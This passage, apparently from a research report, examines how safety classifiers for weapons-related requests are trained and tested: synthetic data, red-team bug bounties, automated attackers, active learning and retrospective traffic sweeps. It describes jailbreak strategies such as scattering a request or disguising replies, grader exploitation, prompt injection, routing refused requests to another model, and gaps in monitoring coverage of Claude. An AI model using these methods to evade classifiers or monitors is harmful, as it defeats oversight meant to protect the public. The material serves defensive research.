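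Beery and colleagues chose deer as their "rare" class even though deer were common, because other cameras had taken thousands of pictures of them that could be used for testing. An AI company could copy this design by picking a harmful category with plenty of real requests, such as fraud, training a classifier for it on synthetic positives alone, and then measuring recall on the real requests. The result would not transfer exactly to biological weapons, where requests are more technical and attackers may be more careful, but it would at least show how far recall falls between the company's own synthetic examples and real requests.

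### Finding what is missing

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen language models, looks for gaps in a synthetic set by examining a model's internal activations. The team uses sparse autoencoders, which break these activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. It runs existing safety examples through the model and notes which features never become active. Another language model picks out those relevant to safety, and a generator writes prompts from their descriptions. The team keeps only the prompts that activate the intended feature.

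The resulting examples covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of untargeted synthetic examples left substantial gaps. Coverage was high partly because the method discards prompts that miss their target. The team also tested whether the examples improve training, which matters more. They trained a model on 4,000 existing safety examples plus 4,000 new ones. It decided what to refuse with 77.75% accuracy when the new examples were targeted and 72.00% when they were untargeted.

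All of that gain came from fewer mistaken refusals, which fell from 36.0% to 20.5% of harmless prompts, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 20.0% to 24.0%. That could be a good trade for a general chatbot, but it is a poor one if the aim is to catch rare catastrophic requests. The experiment also trained a model to refuse rather than training a separate classifier, and tested it on prompts that GPT-4 wrote. The method may still be good for listing neglected subjects for experts to review, though it cannot find a danger that the model has no feature for.

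A synthetic set can also have gaps in style. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish classifier for five categories, including crime and self-harm. Most of their training texts were statements, while the prompts in their main test were commands such as "Write how...". They used a commercial GPT-5 model to generate short commands in the same style.

The model's own content filter blocked all but 14 of 200 requests for self-harm examples. The researchers then used a program that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts, rather than trying to get around the filter. As a result, the examples were most formulaic in the category that most needed variety. A small company building a biological-weapons classifier with a rented model would probably face the same obstacle, while Anthropic can use its own helpful-only model.

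Górski and colleagues report that F1 for crime, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added 340 synthetic crime prompts. This is much less impressive than it looks, because 505 of the 520 test prompts were about crime. A classifier that flagged everything would get the same score:

F1 = (2 × true positives) ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + misses) = 1,010 ÷ 1,025 = 0.985

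An earlier version of the classifier, without those 340 prompts, also scored 0.985. The researchers found that thresholds fitted to this test made the final classifier label every safe text as crime.

The ablations by Górski and colleagues are more convincing. Removing all the synthetic data from one configuration lowered its average F1 across the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472, although removing only the crime prompts lowered F1 by just 4.6 percentage points. On a separate, machine-translated set of prompts, wrapping the request in role-play or fiction lowered the classifier's F1 by 1.9 points and that of a rival Polish classifier by 8.7 points. The gap between those two drops could be chance, but it suggests that matching the style of the original test prompts also helped on other prompts. Górski and colleagues knew what style to match because they had the test prompts, whereas a developer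 of a biological-weapons classifier has no comparable sample of attackers' writing.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to synthetic data is that a language model writes the requests its training and instructions make likely, which may differ from those attackers send. Models tend to write complete, tidy questions that are obviously about the subject. A real person might misspell the key word, paste in a table without explanation, or ask only about one routine step in the middle of a project. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that classifiers trained on clean synthetic text may struggle with real text full of typos and slang.

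Style is easier to fix because developers can add typos automatically. Missing content is a bigger problem. If the rules and the generator both leave out a route to a weapon, paraphrasing the existing examples will not add it. A test set from the same source will also leave it out, so it cannot reveal the gap.

Suppose a share *g* of real dangerous requests resemble the synthetic ones. Then:

real recall = *g* × recall on requests like the synthetic ones + (1 − *g*) × recall on all others

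A test on synthetic examples measures the classifier's recall only on requests that resemble those examples. Recall on all real catastrophic requests also depends on its recall on the others and on *g*, the share of real requests that resemble the synthetic ones. Suppose recall is 95% on requests that resemble the synthetic ones and 30% on the rest. Overall recall is then 62.5% if *g* is 50%, and *g* would have to be about 92% for overall recall to reach 90%. The synthetic test result is 95% in both cases, and no company has enough real positives to estimate *g*.

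Research on other prompt classifiers suggests that the problem is serious. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when he held out some examples from every dataset, as is usual, than when he held out a whole dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features he examined were shortcuts that depended on the dataset. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the prompts contained plenty of incidental information that the probes could exploit.

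*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports an even larger drop in a safety-classification competition, where one model's F1 fell from 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data to 0.448 on the competition's test data. Neither study dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and the datasets differed in labeling, subject, and style. A company that writes one careful constitution for one purpose may see a smaller drop, but it can't use a score on same-source data to estimate performance elsewhere.

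The objection applies less to output classifiers, because the text they read in deployment does come from a language model. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, relied on this to generate examples for a classifier that detects health advice. They took existing texts, asked a model what question each text might answer, and had the model answer that question. The new answers cover roughly the same subject but in a model's style. People labeled one example from each cluster of similar answers, and the rest of the cluster was given the same label.

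On HeAL, a benchmark for detecting health advice, a classifier trained only on synthetic data was 82.09% accurate, compared with 81.34% for one trained on existing real datasets. The classifier trained on synthetic data had higher precision (92.46% compared with 86.73%) but lower recall (76.35% compared with 81.33%), so it missed more health advice. For catastrophic requests, misses are a worse kind of error than false alarms.

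An output classifier still depends on the prompts used to generate its training data, so if no prompt covers a certain technique, no synthetic answers will cover it either. But a detailed answer may be easier to recognize than the disguised question that produced it, because the answer has to contain the useful information.

### How far the remedies help

Using several generators is the easiest remedy. Models differ in how they phrase things, so a classifier trained on text from several is less likely to rely on one model's phrasing. There is little evidence that this also fills gaps in content. Padhi and colleagues generated prompts with two models, but both came from the Mixtral family. The Qwen team replaced its usual generators with a Gemini model and got very similar results. This shows that the method does not depend on one generator, but similar results would also be expected if different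 models wrote much the same things. Fomin trained probes on 17 datasets of varied origin, and they still did much worse on the eighteenth, so varied training data does not guarantee that a classifier will work well on new data.

Expert seeds, which are examples or topics supplied by specialists, address content directly. An expert may know which mundane step would hold up a real weapons project, while a generator is more likely to write about the dramatic ones. Few-shot generation can then turn one expert example into many. However, the results from *A Holistic Approach* do not separate the value of the seeds from that of having more data. Experts can also seed only the routes they know about and are allowed to discuss. In the nuclear case, secrecy rules limited what the government's experts could give Anthropic.

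Experts can also check the finished examples. Padhi and colleagues had people label about 2,000 of their synthetic prompt-response pairs, with three people judging each pair. This finds bad labels but doesn't supply examples that the generator missed.

The evidence for using real harmless text is stronger. HaloGuard's developers imitated the style of real prompts because free-form synthetic prompts were too clean and uniform. The survey recommends keeping some real examples in the training set as an anchor. But Cheng and colleagues got slightly lower accuracy from mixing real and synthetic data than from using either alone, and got their best result by training first on a mixture and then on synthetic data only.

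Test sets of real requests are the strongest remedy, and they work well for measuring false positives. For measuring recall, they are available only in stand-in categories such as self-harm or fraud. They also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used a million real chatbot queries to study how prompts change over time and differ between groups of users and regions. A test set built from last year's traffic may be a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in a new product for laboratories.

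### A checklist for a synthetic set

One easy check is a two-sample test, in which a simple classifier is trained to tell two sets of prompts apart. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used one to compare training prompts with test prompts. When both sets came from the same source, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A company with no real positives can still compare synthetic harmless prompts with real harmless prompts on the same subject. If the two are easy to tell apart, the synthetic positives probably look artificial too.

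| What to check | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ask an expert who has not seen the rules to list dangerous kinds of request, then look for each one in the set | Whole topics are missing, or a few topics supply most of the examples |
| Variety of ideas | Count the distinct requests before translation and paraphrase | A huge set grew from a few hundred requests |
| Generator refusals | Record how often the generator refused or a filter blocked it, by topic | The most dangerous topics have the fewest or most formulaic examples |
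| Labels | Have experts label a random sample without seeing the intended labels | Errors are concentrated near the boundary |
| Shortcuts | Compare the sources, languages, lengths and styles of positives and negatives | A classifier can guess the label without reading the request |
| Hard negatives | Check what differs within each harmful and harmless pair | Only the stated purpose changes |
| Realism | Run a two-sample test on synthetic and real harmless prompts about the same subject | AUC is far above 0.50 |
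| Independence of the test | Remove duplicates and close paraphrases, then hold out whole topics and generators | Recall falls sharply on a topic or generator kept out of training |
| Trivial baselines | Score a classifier that flags everything and one that only looks for keywords | Either one comes close to the real classifier |
| Transfer to real requests | Use the same method on a more common harm and test it on real positives | Recall is much lower than on synthetic positives |

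## Collecting examples from red teams

When a classifier blocks a red teamer's prompt, the red teamer rewrites it and tries again, as an attacker would. Developers write synthetic examples from a fixed recipe and don't revise them this way, so red-team prompts are the closest most companies have to requests from someone determined to get through.

Anthropic trained its first-generation classifiers on many known disguises, but Cunningham and colleagues report that further adversarial testing found two kinds of attack that still worked. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a longer text. The other gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it. More synthetic data could not have fixed that, so Anthropic switched to exchange classifiers, which evaluate the reply together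 with the prompt.

### Setting up a bug bounty

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported a two-month bug bounty that offered outsiders money to find flaws in a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 after a language model scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

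Anthropic gave every red teamer the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous to spread, since hundreds of strangers would be trying to obtain them. But a real attacker needs answers to other questions. The choice of questions also affects how many reports succeed. Only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions close to what attackers would need to know, but those are the least safe to hand out.

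Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and $95,000 in total. To judge the answers, Anthropic collected several answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model list the key points they shared. Another model counted how many of those points appeared in a red teamer's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical one from the helpful-only model. Because half was enough to get paid, participants had little reason to look for attacks that produced better answers.

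For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. They also received a description of the system's design. The feedback and the description made their work easier than a real attacker's, partly because a novice usually cannot tell whether a technical answer is right.

### What the bounty found

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, although nine contained answers at that level to more than six. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

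Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and a survey of 69 participants, who may have overstated their hours. If people discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept in a public product. The bounty therefore showed that a classifier can be very hard to beat when it is allowed to refuse that much. Anthropic later replayed a tenth of the red teamers' prompts against an improved version that refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded. But the red teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and would have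 adapted them to the new version.

Many of the highest-scoring reports came from participants who had exploited the grading rather than bypassed the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was about something harmless, and the answer still contained enough of the expected technical terms to score well. Others asked for very long answers, which scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues reviewed some of these answers and judged them much less useful than the helpful-only model's.

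Someone has to check whether each red-team prompt is still a harmful request before it is used for training, as well as for scoring. When Anthropic gave a sample of the prompts to a helpful-only model with no classifiers, only about 16% produced an answer that passed. A developer who labeled every prompt as a positive would include many that had lost their harmful meaning, and the classifier would learn to flag similar harmless questions.

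One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let part of a reply reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. A real attacker could have used the same error. Red teamers attack the whole system, so they can find faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step process. They assume that a person gets each step right 95% of the time with detailed help and 50% of the time with partial help. Based on the most successful red teamer, they assume that someone facing the classifiers gets detailed help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest:

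chance of success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then lower than with an unguarded model by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)^50, or about 36,000.

Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people may recover from mistakes by asking again. If a person could notice each failure and retry the step once with the same odds, the classifiers' estimated benefit would fall from a factor of 36,000 to about 13.

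### A second test, open to the public

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude with classifiers meant to block requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, and that they spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the company's bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, and it is apparently referring to this test.

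The two tests involved similar amounts of work, and one success in 3,700 hours is easily consistent with the bounty's result. But participants in the public test got immediate feedback from an automatic grader, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, Anthropic could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those users found.

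### Comparing systems by vulnerabilities per query

Cunningham and colleagues used red teams to compare four later systems by counting each system's high-risk vulnerabilities. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Because the red teams tested some systems far more than others, the researchers divided each system's count by its number of red-team queries.

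The last column below adds 95% Poisson intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved each rate. For a single discovery, for instance, the upper limit is the expected number *λ* at which one or fewer discoveries would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* = 5.57

Dividing 5.57 by 198,000 queries gives 28.1 per million.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval per million |
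|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system, with a linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system's measured rate is less than a third of the oldest system's, but their intervals mostly overlap. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison of the two systems is better. If both were equally hard to break, the production system would have had one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence that it is more robust than the oldest system is therefore weak, and a single discovery is not enough to establish that it is more robust than the other two.

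The case for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems use them, and together these systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the newer systems were no better than the oldest one, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations all treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the program for the two most recent systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, gave bonuses for more detailed answers, paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. Larger prizes and better guidance should lead to more discoveries and lower pay for partial successes should lead to fewer, but nobody can tell from the counts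 which effect was larger.

Red-teaming results for the two-stage cascade also depended on who took part. No attack from the bounty program got fully detailed answers to all of the program's questions. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attacks written by models

Human red teaming is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human red teamers produce useful examples but cannot supply the volume and variety that training requires. Automated red teaming instead uses a language model as the attacker. Unlike the generators in the previous section, the attacker tries its prompts on a target and can build on the ones that work.

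Anthropic's version first writes an outline of a long conversation and then fills it in. Successful attacks go into a pool from which the attacker draws examples for later attempts. At first, many attacks that seemed to succeed had not obtained an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues so kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with a helpful-only model's. To keep the training data balanced, they added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

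When Anthropic used these attacks and harmless questions, they generally made up less than 2% of the training data. They improved the bug-bounty prototype, but Anthropic left them out of the later chemical-weapons classifier because the harmless questions were too close to its harmful categories. Hard negatives help only when they are labeled correctly, because a harmful question labeled harmless teaches the classifier to let harmful requests through.

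OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT‑Red, by self-play, rewarding it for making other models fail and rewarding those models for resisting and completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new methods. It specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system will read. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT‑Red found a successful attack 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

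OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, whose Sol version fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. Because the model trained against GPT‑Red, other attackers may succeed more often. OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures than four months earlier on its hardest benchmark for direct injections.

Training an attacker this way against a weapons classifier would be harder. A computer can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but not whether instructions for a weapon would work. The attacker's reward would have to come from a rubric like the one in the bug bounty, and the attacker would probably learn the same tricks for scoring well with useless answers. Training the classifier on those answers would make it better at blocking text that scores well on the rubric, not text that would help someone build a weapon. GPT‑Red also trained the language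 model itself to resist attacks, whereas a safety classifier must judge a conversation it isn't part of.

*DARWIN* (2026) applies the idea to a separate classifier, continually training it on attacks from a model that keeps developing new ones. The classifier averaged 95.0% recall across nine safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks test the classifier better than its own attacker would, but they cannot replace a red team that adapts to the finished system.

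### Learning from a handful of new attacks

A company can watch for new attacks and retrain quickly instead of trying to anticipate every attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known attack strategies. For each strategy, they had a language model turn one successful example into up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful tasks. They then trained an input classifier on the variations and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

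The success rate of further attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and the rate for altered versions that the classifier had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the variations. Training on repeated copies of the original examples left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when training on the full set of variations.

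The experiment was based on the assumption that the company could recognize a successful attack after the fact. This is the difficult part for rare catastrophic requests, because the classifier does not flag attacks that get past it. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response is better suited to Anthropic's main concern, someone who needs dozens of answers over several weeks, because that person may lose access partway through.

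*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, uses commercially. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, both harmful and harmless, and the system keeps all those the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence.

It also keeps some of the easy examples. On requests for help with gambling, training on the hard examples alone gave a recall of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 8.8%. Adding some easy ones improved these to 98.9% and 1.5%.

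A full update took 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language for which its generators wrote poor examples. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss a project spread over a long conversation.

The need for 30 examples is a bigger obstacle for catastrophic requests, because the classifier might have to miss 30 of them before anyone could retrain it. New ways to disguise a request are easier to collect than new kinds of dangerous request. People often try a disguise on less dangerous requests or post it online, and Sangfor's staff gather examples from customers, research papers, security forums and their own exercises. These sources are unlikely to include a new route to a biological weapon.

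### How red teamers differ from real attackers

Red-team data contains many disguised versions of a narrow set of requests. Hundreds of people may find thousands of ways to ask the same eight or ten questions. A real attacker would choose their own questions, and might need to ask only about the few steps they were having trouble with.

Red teamers also have different incentives from attackers. They earn the most for one strategy that works on every question, while an attacker could use a different approach for each. They can also send thousands of suspicious queries without losing their accounts, while an attacker has a reason to make fewer, more careful attempts to avoid drawing attention. Anthropic selected its bounty participants partly for their ethics, and most already had jailbreaking experience. A trained biologist with bad intentions might know nothing about jailbreaks and not need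 one, because the questions would look like ordinary research.

These differences bias measured recall in both directions. A red-team test may understate recall on careless novices who ask openly, because they are easier to catch than skilled red teamers. It may greatly overstate recall on patient experts. A company cannot correct for the bias without knowing how common each kind of attacker is.

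### Splitting the data by person and by attack

Splitting red-team prompts at random into training and test sets can also inflate a classifier's measured recall. Suppose someone finds a promising way to disguise a harmful request and sends 200 slightly different versions of it. If the developer shuffles all the prompts and holds out a fifth for testing, about 160 versions will go into training and 40 into the test. The classifier will recognize most of the 40 because it was trained on nearly identical prompts, so its high recall will be weak evidence of how well it would catch a new person's requests.

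Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not used in training. Some overlap can remain, because two people may learn the same trick from the same forum. Developers should therefore also hold out whole families of attack and some of the target questions. Peng and colleagues did part of this by using different harmful tasks for training and testing.

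The size of the error from a random split is hard to predict. When Fomin held out whole datasets instead of random examples, accuracy on individual datasets changed by 1 to 25 percentage points, so a developer cannot correct a random-split result by subtracting a standard amount.

Even a well-separated test set loses some of its value once developers use it to make decisions. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers by minimizing successful attacks on their test set. This makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, though equal weights were close to the best for their main combination. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks found by the UK government's AI Security Institute both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it. The results can show that the system now stops those jailbreaks, but not that it would stop new ones.

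Repeated attempts by the same people also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. If each person contributes *m* exchanges, and the classifier's results on one person's exchanges have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

effective number of examples = total examples ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

In a hypothetical test set, 70 people each contribute 100 exchanges, and exchanges from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The full set of 7,000 provides only about as much information as 228 independent exchanges. Recruiting another 70 people would double that number, while collecting another 100 exchanges from each of the original 70 would barely change it.

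## Searching real traffic: active learning, retrospective review and anomaly detection

A company's traffic may already contain a few genuine dangerous requests, but they are unlabeled. In the invented service, ten of each day's 100 million exchanges are dangerous. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each exchange can read about 1,000 a day. If they chose exchanges at random, they would find a dangerous one about every 27 years.

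Reviewers who read only what the classifier flags would find a catastrophic request about once every five days, and the classifier already catches those. It would learn more from the ones it misses, which occur about once every two days among the 99.95 million exchanges it does not flag. The methods for finding these misses differ in how they choose what the reviewers read.

| Method | What reviewers read | What it tends to miss |
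|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any exchange, with equal probability | Nearly everything, because positives are so rare |
| Uncertainty sampling | Exchanges that the classifier scores near the middle | Requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless |
| Similarity search | Exchanges or accounts that resemble a known case | Dangers unlike any known case |
| Sweep by a strong language model | Exchanges that a more capable model picks out | Requests that look harmless to that model too |
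| Anomaly score | Exchanges unlike ordinary traffic | Dangerous requests in ordinary wording |

### The active-learning loop

In active learning, the developer trains a classifier, uses its scores on unlabeled traffic to choose the items that look most useful for people to label, and retrains it with the new labels. OpenAI built its early moderation classifier this way, and Markov and colleagues measured how much the method helped.

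OpenAI drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the sample with the latest classifier. It then chose items to label in three ways. It picked some at random, so that part of the training data still reflected ordinary traffic, and others because they scored above a threshold for some category. It chose the rest by uncertainty sampling, which picks the items whose scores are closest to 0.5.

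To test the loop, the researchers started with 6,000 labeled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 to label and retrained the classifier. They repeated the procedure with random selection for comparison. The last two columns below convert their percentages to positives per 2,000 labeled items.

| Category | Share of random items | Share of actively chosen items | Positives per 2,000, random | Positives per 2,000, active |
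|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |

In all eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many positives as random sampling and improved the classifier more. The experiment tested the three selection methods together, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed by itself.

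The rarest category in that experiment was about 3,000 times as common as dangerous exchanges are in the invented service. With the same 22-fold gain, the service's reviewers would find one dangerous exchange about every 450 days. The size of the pool limits discovery even more. A pool of 500,000 exchanges would contain only 0.05 dangerous ones on average, so even perfect selection would find one every 20 rounds on average. A company looking for catastrophic requests therefore has to search all its traffic, which is feasible because its safety classifier already scores every exchange.

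The loop also depends on finding threats early. Thirteen threats found in one round help the next classifier find more, but a round that finds none leaves the classifier no better at recognizing positives. Near the threshold, reviewers mostly find hard negatives, which are still useful for training.

Uncertainty sampling may keep missing some dangerous requests even after more rounds. It selects requests that score near 0.5, so it won't select a disguised request that the classifier scores at 0.001. Reviewers would see that request only if it were in the random part of the sample, which is very unlikely at these base rates.

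To check its labelers, OpenAI also had auditors review, for each category, ten items that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. The first group exposed false positives, and the second gave some idea of what the labelers had missed. A random check would have been nearly useless, because labelers who marked everything harmless would almost always agree with the auditor.

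OpenAI looked for other labeling mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a classifier on each half and using it to score the other. It audited some of the items where the score contradicted the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabeled the whole disputed group. In catastrophic categories, a rare true positive unlike anything in the other half could be mistaken for a labeling error, so an expert should make the final decision on these labels.

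### Starting from a known case

Once a company has found one dangerous exchange, it can look for similar ones, for example by converting each exchange into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and retrieving those closest to the known case. This works well for finding rewordings and reused jailbreaks, but less well for undisguised scientific questions, because the exchanges closest to a dangerous virology question are mostly ordinary virology questions.

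Searching for connected accounts can uncover much more. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The text made the research seem civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude.

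A similarity search on the grant application would not have found the platform's software, even though the software was relevant to the classifier. The developers were building a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A request for such code doesn't mention a virus, so a biological classifier is unlikely to flag it.

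However, a connection between accounts is not enough to label their requests as positive. In another investigation, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group building software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A developer who labeled everything from the nine accounts as positive would teach the classifier to flag ordinary programming.

Searches are also limited to the conversations a company stores. The platform's scientists used Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the content of their conversations was not stored. Anthropic learned about them largely because the developers did their own work outside that service. When content isn't stored, a classifier that runs during the conversation may be the only way to detect a dangerous request.

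### Sweeping 133 million contractor exchanges

A strong language model can now read far more traffic than people can, and a company can run it afterward, when speed matters less. Anthropic had to do this after discovering that some of its traffic had run without biological classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and affected the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges there.

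The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nobody received any sign of a problem. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message people had sent during the period.

The sweep flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

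Deliberate tests therefore accounted for at least 378 of the 1,197 flags, or about a third. Nearly all the flags could have been tests, depending on what Anthropic's own teams were doing. A company that counted every flag as an attempted attack would greatly overestimate the base rate and end up with a training set made mostly of prompts from its own teams and red teamers.

The 62 transcripts that staff had to read were about one in every two million exchanges. At that rate, reviewers would have to read only 47 transcripts a day from a sweep of the invented service. Even if they had to review every flag, of which there were 1,197, they would get about 900 a day, which the ten reviewers could handle. A sweep is the only one of these methods that could plausibly cover all the traffic within the review budget. It would shift the expense from people to computers. If reading one exchange cost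 a tenth of a cent, for example, sweeping the service would cost $100,000 a day.

### What the sweep implies about base rates

Finding no clear misuse in 133 million exchanges would be strong evidence that it is extremely rare if the sweep would have caught every dangerous exchange. If the expected number of dangerous exchanges were *λ*, the chance of finding none would be e^(−*λ*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3. The result would then rule out, with 95% confidence, a base rate above 3 in 133 million, or about one in 44 million.

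But exchanges are not independent. One person with a weapons project might have thousands of exchanges about it, while everyone else has none, so it makes more sense to count people. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of 3 in 50,000, or about one person in 17,000. In a service with 100 million users, that would allow for up to 6,000 such people. If the sweep would have caught only 30% of them, the limit would rise to one in 5,000.

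Contractors should also be less likely than the public to pursue a weapons project, because they have employers, work on assigned tasks and mostly had short conversations. But outside vendors vetted them, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Anthropic also thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red teamer.

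An attacker working as a red-teamer would be very hard to find afterward, because dangerous requests are part of the job. Even if the sweep flagged every one, staff would assume they were tests. Anthropic's staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had come from a real attacker, the chance that it was in the sample was only about 8%, and a reader might not have recognized it. Comparing each transcript with the contractor's assignment would be a better check than reading more transcripts.

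The result is useful for traffic like this, but the public base rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It was more concerned that the discovery suggested there might be other unknown gaps of the same kind.

### How a sweep misses things

Sonnet 5 would probably recognize an open request for a weapon, but its recall on disguised requests is less certain. The absence of clear misuse among the flagged transcripts does not show whether there was misuse in those it did not flag. The sweep examined what people had typed, and if the model judged those messages without Claude's replies, it would have shared the weakness of input classifiers, which cannot measure how much detail an answer contained.

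A sweep can miss an incident if it never scans the transcript that contains it. Anthropic (2026) describes such a case in its investigation of Claude's behavior during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. An AI agent that helped find those transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

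Adding a second filter can also lose true positives. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use Claude, looking for harmful actions by the model rather than weapons requests. The blogger thezvi describes this monitoring in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One monitor checks all of Claude's output from the most common agent software. Another checks a quarter of the exchanges in which Claude might take a consequential action. For some less risky traffic, the sampling rate is a small fraction of one percent.

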